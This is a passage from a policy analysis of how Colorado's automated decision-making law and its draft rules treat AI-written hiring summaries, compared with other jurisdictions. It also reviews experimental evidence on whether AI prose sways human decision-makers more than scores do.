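The exclusion for summaries without a judgement lists output forms much like those in New York's law, including all three of that law's examples of simplified output (a score, a classification and a recommendation). The legislature moved the form test from the main definition to an exception.

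The exclusion for summarising tools could be wider, because it has no such list. A vendor could argue that its product only summarises, so the act doesn't apply even if a summary calls someone "a careful bookkeeper". The word "solely" allows a better reading, in which a tool that adds its own assessment does more than summarise. The vendor's reading would also make the exclusion for summaries without a judgement almost redundant.

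The phrase "human review of administrative processing" is also odd, and may be a slip for "or administrative processing". Read literally, it might not cover a recruiter's review of job applications. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* omits "of administrative processing" and describes the exclusion as covering tools that present information "for human review". If the state reads it the same way, the exclusion will cover far more hiring software.

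The exclusion for conversational systems suits a chatbot on a bank's website that answers questions about loans. It doesn't help an employer that sets up a general chatbot to assess applicants, even if the provider's use policy prohibits that. A recruiter who pastes in one résumé without telling anyone is a harder case, because the exclusion requires that no "person" intend the system for such a decision, and the recruiter arguably does.

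### What "other inference" adds

The attorney general must adopt rules on the act's notices and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and may clarify what it means to "materially influence" a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) proposed to define "other inference" as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion reached by the ADMT".

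This would close much of the gap for prose. "Solid, if narrow" is an opinion about an applicant and "a careful bookkeeper" is a characterization, and neither needs to include a number or a prediction. The mortgage memo's remark that the applicant's recent record is "hard to judge" would probably count too, although the memo's advice to ask for a larger deposit is already a recommendation.

It would not clearly cover the factual summary of the payroll applicant. "She left one job in March and started another fourteen months later" is an objective statement. If the model writes "a significant gap", the adjective may make the sentence a characterization. As in New York, a vendor could tell the model to avoid such adjectives, and the summary could still be slanted.

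The Department's proposal also repeats the exclusion for tools used solely to summarise or draft, and concludes that their output cannot materially influence a decision in the legal sense. It does not cover the case where a summarising tool produces an opinion. An example of a one-page résumé summary, with and without an evaluative sentence, would help employers and applicants more than the general definition does.

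### What it means to materially influence a decision

Under the act, an output counts only if it is more than a de minimis, or negligible, factor in the decision and affects the outcome. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. An output can affect the outcome by ranking people, recommending something or "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". The last phrase suits summaries well. If a recruiter stops reading applications because the summaries are quicker to read, the tool has changed how the employer makes the decision, even if nobody can say which applicants lost out.

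The Department proposed two standards for deciding whether a factor is negligible. Under Standard 1, a factor is negligible only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even when other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is negligible if it is not "a substantial factor", and it may not be substantial if independent factors played "a significantly larger role".

Suppose a recruiter relies mostly on a skills test and uses the summaries to decide close cases. Standard 1 would cover the summaries, because their influence on close cases is more than trivial. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the skills test played a significantly larger role than the summaries.

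According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the Department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft on October 6. The Chamber supports that choice, but Standard 2 fits the statute poorly. It would bring back the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 test, which the legislature replaced with "non-de minimis factor".

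Even Standard 2 covers more than New York's law. In New York, a score can fall outside the law if a recruiter's opinion carries equal weight. Colorado would probably cover that score, because the opinion does not play a significantly larger role than the score. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes an example in which an employer tells a rejected candidate that it gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores.

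### The presumption of influence

Both standards would make influence easier to prove by presuming it when four conditions hold. The output must constrain the options, set a threshold, or contain a score, a recommendation, another inference or a similar result, and it must be about the person concerned. The decision-maker must have seen it before or during the decision, or the employer must have used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. The output must also be "consistent with the outcome".

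The employer can then try to rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it could show that the recruiter recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, it could show that the recruiter understood the subject, had authority to decide, and independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" because it treats a trained reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool for independent reasons as having followed it. On this argument, employers are penalised for using accurate tools and have less reason to pay for human review. The point about causation is right, but it applies to presumptions in general, and the employer can record what the recruiter read and thought, which an applicant can't know. The complaint about human review is weaker, since independent review rebuts the presumption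 under Standard 2.

The presumption has a different weakness when the output is prose. A score of 62 is consistent with rejection if the recruiter interviews only people above 70, but a summary that mentions eleven years of experience and a fourteen-month gap is consistent with either an interview or a rejection. If the summary contains no inference, the presumption doesn't apply. If it contains both "a careful bookkeeper" and "a worrying gap", each side can quote the phrase that supports its case.

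Independent review is also harder to show when the output is text. A recruiter can read an application, form a view and then look at a score. If she reads a summary first, she may open the application already looking for the gap it mentions. Her review would still formally count as independent, and she might believe that it was.

Applied to the payroll applicant, the act and the proposed presumption give these results:

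| Output | Is it excluded? | Would the state presume influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 62 | No | Yes, if the recruiter saw it and interviews only people above 70 |
| "Do not interview" | No | Yes, if the recruiter saw it and rejected her |
| Summary with no recommendation | Probably, if it only reports facts; probably not, if it gives an opinion of her | Not if it only reports facts; doubtful if it contains both praise and criticism |
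| Drafted rationale for rejection | Probably not, if the model writes it before the decision; probably, if the model writes it afterwards | Yes, if the recruiter read it before rejecting her |

A vendor might call the rationale a draft and claim the exclusion for drafting tools. That argument is unconvincing when no one has decided yet, because a draft that gives reasons for rejecting someone implies a recommendation to reject them. It is much stronger after the decision, because the text can no longer affect the outcome and the act treats the "communication of decisions" as routine.

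### What the applicant can find out

If the act covers the summary, the applicant gets more from it than she would from New York's audit. Under the August draft, the employer would have to give the principal reasons for rejecting her. If one of them was an inference, the notice would have to identify the inference and the personal data behind it. It might say, for example, that the employer doubted her commitment because of her employment dates. A score would be treated similarly, and the notice would have to include the number.

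Explaining how a language model influenced a decision could be difficult. Fisher Phillips notes that, to comply, a deployer would have to be able to explain how the AI influenced the decision and used the person's data. The Department's draft calls for developers to supply instructions, where appropriate, for working out the "reasoning and primary factors" behind an output. The employer could not rely on the model's own explanation and would need to test the model on altered applications, as a lender would.

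The Department did have language models in mind. In one of its examples, a company that builds an application on other companies' models must obtain the documentation for those models and pass it on to customers. But a model's general documentation is unlikely to explain why its output emphasized one woman's career gap.

The right to correction lets the applicant fix wrong employment dates, but the act does not require an employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the summary describes her as "unsettled" because of a wrong date, the employer has to fix the date but can apparently keep the adjective. According to Crenshaw, the October draft would at least let the applicant see the inferences about her in full. The Chamber wants to limit this access to the categories of data behind the inferences, partly to protect proprietary models. That limit makes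 some sense for a fraud score that a customer could try to manipulate, but much less for a sentence about someone's career.

She can also ask for meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override, which leaves out the requirements that matter most here. A reviewer who has to read the primary evidence has to open the application and can see what the model left out, which makes this requirement the best remedy for a slanted summary.

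Meaningful human review takes place after an adverse decision. It does not exempt employers whose recruiters read the application the first time, although that reading could help rebut the presumption of influence.

### How other laws define influence

California has two sets of rules with very different thresholds. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this means using the output without human involvement. Involvement counts only if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble Colorado's Standard 2, but in California meeting them takes the technology outside the rules altogether.

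The form of the output makes no difference under this test, because a tool falls outside the rules if the recruiter properly weighs its score or summary. The drawback is that most written assessments will be exempt, since people normally read them before deciding. The rules would still apply to an employer whose staff approve the model's written recommendations without looking at anything else.

The California Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination regulations, chose a much lower threshold. Its rules, which took effect in October 2025, cover a computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making". A factual summary does the latter almost by definition. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, but their central duty under the rules is to avoid discriminating, which they already had to do.

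Illinois took a similar approach in HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act from January 2026. Its definition of AI includes "content" as an output, as the EU AI Act's does, and it applies when an employer uses AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions. The employer must give notice and must not use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect. Because the law applies to the use of AI, the notice duty doesn't depend on proving how much weight a recruiter gave to an AI-written paragraph.

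Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and binds government departments, not private employers. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. Under the government's guide to its scope, assisting includes presenting relevant information to an official, as well as producing scores and recommendations. The directive can therefore cover a factual summary, while Colorado's exclusions make it doubtful that Colorado's law would. The directive limits the burden differently, by requiring an impact assessment and imposing heavier duties on systems with greater potential effects.

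These laws suggest that a broad definition is easier to accept when the duty is light or already exists. Employers can reasonably object to an annual independent audit of every summariser, but they have less reason to object to a notice requirement, or to a ban on discrimination that also applies to a recruiter's handwritten notes.

### Discrimination law without an AI trigger

The oldest American example is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. The guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, define a selection procedure as any measure or procedure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. The definition covers procedures ranging from written tests to "informal or casual interviews and unscored application forms".

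An unscored summary fits this definition if the employer uses it as a basis for its decision. The guidelines also avoid the main problem with auditing text, because they compare the rates at which an employer selects people from each group, not the outputs of a tool. In the invented example of 200 men and 200 women, the employer could have calculated the impact ratio of 0.74 from its interview records without reading the summaries, but it could not have learned the cause from those records.

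The guidelines do favor scores in one respect. If an unscored procedure has an adverse impact, they advise the employer to remove the impact, convert the procedure to a scored one and validate it, or otherwise justify keeping it. An employer could follow this advice by replacing its summaries with ratings, but the ratings might be no better at identifying good candidates.

Federal agencies are withdrawing their support for the guidelines, but Congress wrote disparate impact into employment discrimination law in 1991. An applicant normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the harm, but the statute allows a court to treat an employer's whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That could help an applicant who can't separate the effect of the model's summary from the effect of the recruiter's judgement.

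*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known test of how this law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its screening tools. In July 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers because its software allegedly took part in their decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

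That reasoning doesn't require a score. A vendor of written recommendations could be an agent on the same theory, since its software would also take part in decisions. A vendor of purely factual summaries has a better defence because it can argue that it only supplies information and the employer decides. The vendor's liability therefore depends partly on how much its software influences the decision, but the employer is responsible for its own decisions either way.

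Applicants may find it harder to bring such a case over AI summaries. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. If a recruiter reads a slanted summary and rejects the applicant during working hours, the timing gives no sign that software influenced the decision.

Colorado's act supports this kind of claim without creating a new one. Developers and deployers can both be liable, in proportion to their fault, under state discrimination law for a decision that their technology materially influenced. An employer cannot defend itself by blaming the software, and a contract generally cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination. A developer is liable only if the employer used the system as the developer intended, marketed or configured it. A company that sells a plain summariser and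 warns customers not to use it for hiring has some protection against liability for customers who ignore the warning.

### Choosing between the triggers

Business groups mainly object that Colorado's test covers too much. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, says "non-de minimis" is a far lower threshold than California's and warns that unclear rules could disrupt routine business. It wants the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act when a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if they consult the output. The Chamber also wants to exempt tools that apply criteria people set in advance, such as an eligibility cut-off. At the October hearing, groups from technology, banking and other industries raised concerns about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance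 Window*.

The concern about routine tools is fair. Recruiters use software to search their email and tidy their notes, and notifying applicants about each program would help nobody. But the proposed test of human authority is a poor solution. Almost every recruiter who reads a summary has full authority to ignore it, including one who never does, so the test would exempt most written assessments without anyone checking whether they affect decisions.

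Consumer and privacy groups have the opposite worry. In joint comments on the draft, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the rules as a positive step but criticised provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

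An employer could appear to meet Standard 2 by having recruiters open every application for a few seconds and tick a box marked "independently reviewed". The record would list substantial information, a competent reviewer and the authority to decide, but an investigator would need more than the ticked box to know whether the summary had determined the outcome. Written evidence of recruiters' views from before they saw the summary, as in Standard 1, is harder to fake and would also show how often they change their minds afterwards.

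A list of output forms avoids this dispute, but vendors can get around the list by having the model write "reasonable fit on paper" instead of a score of 62. An employer can get around an influence test honestly only by changing how it makes decisions, which is closer to the law's purpose. It can also do so dishonestly, with paperwork that understates the model's influence.

A use trigger is harder to avoid, because an employer can hardly deny that software for assessing applicants is used in hiring. It works best for duties that take little effort, such as giving notice, keeping the text the recruiter saw and recording the outcome. Where a law imposes heavier duties on tools that influence decisions, those records would also make the influence easier to investigate. Colorado requires deployers to keep records that are "reasonably necessary" to show compliance, but an employer that considers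 its summariser excluded has no reason under the act to keep any.

The state is also unlikely to check many of those exclusions. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties, and companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation first. According to Crenshaw, the Department plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

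## Does prose sway the person deciding as much as a score does?

The experiments so far give no good reason to assume that prose sways people less than a score does. Few of them compare a score with written advice that carries the same information, and the closest ones tested puzzles and fact-checking rather than decisions about job applicants, borrowers or patients. There is better evidence that recommendations sway people more than neutral descriptions do, and that a summary has more effect when people read it before the source.

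The answer affects how strict the rules for text should be. A legislature could reasonably ask less of employers who use written summaries if those summaries changed far fewer decisions than scores do. But if summaries change as many decisions or more, lighter rules would leave applicants with less protection against the same harm.

### How experiments detect automation bias

People show automation bias when they follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. To detect it, researchers need cases with known answers and advice that is sometimes wrong. They then check whether people who see wrong advice make more mistakes than people who see correct advice or none.

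*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists put mammograms into standard categories. A suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product, appeared beside each image. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

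A bare category, the kind of output that format-based rules cover, can therefore mislead even experts. The review suggests that fluent text could make the bias worse, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Following a tool isn't always a mistake. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 1,108 candidates for four real jobs, who had all completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw the resulting report, which consisted mainly of skill ratings and a score out of 100, and others saw only the usual application materials. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the report later passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with it, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. Recruiters who saw the report chose people with better AI ratings but weaker résumé scores, so it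 changed their decisions. The report also linked to a full transcript of the interview, which recruiters typically did not open.

### Telling people what to do

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of giving people the same advice. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send medical help or, if they thought he might turn violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

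Some participants also received advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. One group saw the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Another saw it as a description, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The flag appeared whenever the instruction version would have recommended calling the police.

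Without advice, participants showed no significant racial or religious bias. With biased instructions, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for others. With biased flags, neither difference was significant.

That does not prove the flags were harmless. The clinicians' estimate for African-American men was 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.65), and that interval includes the 1.54 for instructions. The evidence on whether people followed the advice is stronger. A biased model's instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, while its flag had no detectable effect. Clinicians did respond to flags from an unbiased version of the model, though less strongly than to its instructions.

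Neither version was a score, but Adam and colleagues consider the flag similar to one because both indicate a risk without recommending an action. If they are right, a sentence of advice may sway people more than a score does, and a law covering only scores would miss the more influential output.

The largest hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), tested recommendations alone. It covered 1,526 résumé-screening decisions by 528 people. In each, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men for an interview, and a simulated AI recommended some of the candidates. Four were qualified, of whom two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

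For high-status jobs, participants chose more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time when they had no recommendations. This rose to 75% when the AI moderately favoured White candidates and to 90% when it recommended only White candidates. When it recommended only non-White candidates, the figure fell to 9%.

These are very large effects, but the researchers had chosen qualified candidates who were about equally good. Participants lost nothing by following the AI, and doing so was a reasonable way to break a tie. The study shows how easily a recommendation can bias a decision, but not that people will follow one against clear evidence. The participants were also people paid to take part online rather than professional recruiters, and the recommendations were labels without any prose.

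### Giving reasons with the advice

Language models usually give reasons along with their advice. Those reasons could help readers notice a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors in the advice on three of the patients. Those doctors scored 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

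The trial shows that wrong written advice can do real damage even when using it is optional. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from being misled, because the comparison group had correct advice on every patient, and that help may account for some of the difference. No group received a diagnosis without reasons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the diagnosis.

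Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did vary the reasons. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

| Output | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% | +5.0 points, not significant |
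| Ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 63–80% for the top diagnosis | +2.5 points, not significant |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% | +12.2 points |

Radiologists who read detailed reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation, and they were slightly more likely to follow correct ones. Radiologists given the ranked list did much worse. These results are evidence against the FDA's 2022 argument that a single answer is more likely than a list of options to cause automation bias. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it.

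The formats are hard to compare fairly because GPT-4's diagnoses also changed with the format. It was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, but its top answer was wrong on seven when it wrote a list. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

Most randomised evidence on language-model advice for doctors comes from written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out.

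### Comparing numbers with prose

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing numbers and prose. Participants answered ten questions with an AI's suggested answers, six of which were right. One group also saw the AI's probability for each possible answer, and another saw a written explanation from a language model. The researchers tested both visual pattern puzzles and verbal questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

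| | Visual puzzles: probabilities | Visual puzzles: prose | Verbal questions: probabilities | Verbal questions: prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 76% | 84% | 55% | 89% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 38% | 16% | 35% | 48% |

Prose seemed to make errors harder to catch in the visual puzzles, although the differences among the formats narrowly missed statistical significance. On the verbal questions, people who read prose did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This may be because people can check a verbal argument against a verbal question more easily than they can check a description of a pattern.

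Each group had only 20 people. For the visual puzzles, the probabilities and the explanations came from different AI models. For the verbal questions, the paper reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for catching errors, which looks like a copying mistake.

The LSAT results offer little reassurance about résumé summaries, even though both are verbal. The LSAT participants had the whole question in front of them and still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. A recruiter who reads only the summary has nothing to check it against.

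*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested the effect of adding prose to a score. In the experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. Two of the three groups also read an explanation, one group of the verdict and the other of the percentage. People used the verdict in 54% of cases without an explanation, and in 58% and 52% with the two kinds of explanation. These differences were not significant.

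The explanations did seem to reduce how much people checked. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the source documents, compared with 57% and 55% in the other groups. A study that measured only final decisions would have missed this. But the experiment cannot show what happens when prose replaces a number, because every group had the number.

*Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) varied the tone of AI explanations without changing their content. In one of its tasks, though, the AI gave a risk score for reoffending together with about 50 words of explanation, so here too the effect of the words is hard to separate from that of the score.

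Too few studies of this kind exist to settle the question. In their review of hiring systems, Zhao and Wei recommend an experiment that compares people working alone with people who see an AI's prediction, with or without a rationale. This would usefully test drafted rationales, but it would not cover a summary that makes no prediction, like the payroll applicant's.

### Choosing which facts people see

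A summary can change a decision without recommending anything, because it affects what the reader knows. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, argues that AI systems don't provide neutral information even when they only describe a case. The results on hotline flags don't contradict this, because participants who saw a flag could also read the full description of the call and disagree with the flag. A recruiter who reads only the payroll applicant's summary can't see what it leaves out.

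Models sometimes change the emphasis of what they summarise. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examined four older models' summaries of news interviews and product reviews. About 22% of the summaries differed from their source in overall tone (positive, neutral or negative), and about 6% clearly favoured the beginning of the source over its middle. The researchers did not test whether these changes affected anyone's decisions.

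In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured readers' reactions. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. After reading a product's description, some participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and then four of the reviews, while others read the reviews first. Each summary was either positive or negative, and the two versions covered the same features.

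By the study's estimates, summaries moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when read before the reviews and by 0.4 points when read after them. Negative summaries read first had the largest effect, about 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 for positive ones. Part of that gap may exist because people already liked the products from their descriptions and had little room to like them more.

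A recruiter who reads a summary that dwells on a career gap before reading the application is in the situation where summaries influenced shoppers most in this study. But the shoppers had little at stake, and the researchers edited the summaries to be much more one-sided than real ones.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), a larger experiment with 2,004 people, found that AI summaries placed above or among search results also shifted people's views on public issues towards the summary's position. Neither experiment tested an accurate but selective summary, which is the payroll applicant's problem.

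Some evidence from medicine suggests that professionals can resist written output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors received assessments written by a language model. The researchers could not distinguish those doctors' notes from the notes of other doctors, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, although an assessment could change individual decisions without leaving a pattern in the notes. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, some doctors ignored the summaries entirely after noticing what they thought were minor errors. People may therefore underuse summaries with obvious slips and still rely too much on those with omissions they can't see.

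### Do checking, training or deciding first help?

Reading the source is the best-supported way to limit a summary's influence. In the shopping experiment, summaries had less than half as much effect on people who had already read the reviews. Reviews also changed the minds of people who had read the summary first, especially when the reviews and the summary disagreed.

That experiment showed everyone the reviews, but in ordinary work people may not open the source. In a further analysis of the fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% when they had not. This is weaker support, because people may have turned to the evidence when they already doubted the AI.

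The evidence on training is limited. The doctors in Pakistan were vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés. These tests, which employers use in unconscious-bias training, measure how quickly people link social groups with ideas such as high status. Participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

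Warning people that the AI can make errors may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. One of its experiments compared people who knew the AI's error rate with people who knew its success rate and people who knew neither. An employer that had an error rate could easily put it above a summary, but "error" is hard to define for a summary whose sentences are all true.

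If people record a judgement before seeing the AI's text, the text can't influence that judgement, but it can still change their final decision. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer. The explanation did not improve it further and only made people more confident. The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less often they switched to the AI's.

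People resist good advice in the same way. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. An employer that makes recruiters decide before seeing the tool's advice may therefore reduce both the tool's bias and its benefits.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to decide before or after seeing written advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, for instance, studied 50 doctors before and after AI assistance, but it randomised whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman.

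### What the results mean for tests of influence

New York asks whether an output was the only factor, the heaviest factor or one that overruled other conclusions, and Colorado asks whether it materially influenced the decision. An employer's natural evidence on either question is what its recruiters say, but people are poor judges of what influenced them. In about 28% of all cases in the shopping experiment, the summary moved people more than the reviews did, but they ranked the reviews as more helpful. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. In the hiring experiment, some participants called the AI's recommendations unimportant. Strongly biased recommendations that went against racial stereotypes still changed their likelihood of favouring White candidates by 49 percentage points on average. (Recommendations that matched the stereotypes changed it by only 4.)

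The New York test is also too narrow to cover the kind of influence these experiments found. Participants in the hiring experiment had the full résumés as well as the recommendations, so an employer in the same position could deny that the AI was the only factor and argue that recruiters gave more weight to experience. Yet the recommendations raised the share of decisions favouring White candidates from 49% to 90%. Colorado's test covers such influence better, because an output can change many close decisions without being the main factor in any of them.

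Even under Colorado's test, such results can't settle an individual case. At least 41 of every 100 decisions would have changed in that example, but nobody could say which ones. Presuming influence is therefore reasonable, and the hotline experiment supports doing so for written recommendations. The state's proposed presumption would not cover purely factual summaries, although the shopping experiment suggests that a one-sided summary can influence people who read it first.

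Timing records are more objective evidence for an investigator than a recruiter's account of the weights. Software can record when a recruiter opened the summary, whether they had already entered a judgement, and whether they opened the application at all. The last record is particularly useful because, in the fact-checking results, people with a written explanation were less likely to open all the sources.

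An employer could measure the influence by withholding summaries from a random sample of applications. Suppose recruiters interview 40% of applicants with career gaps when they read only the application, but 25% when they read a summary first. The summaries would be materially influencing decisions about those applicants, even if the recruiters believed otherwise. The payroll applicant still could not prove that she lost an interview because of her summary.
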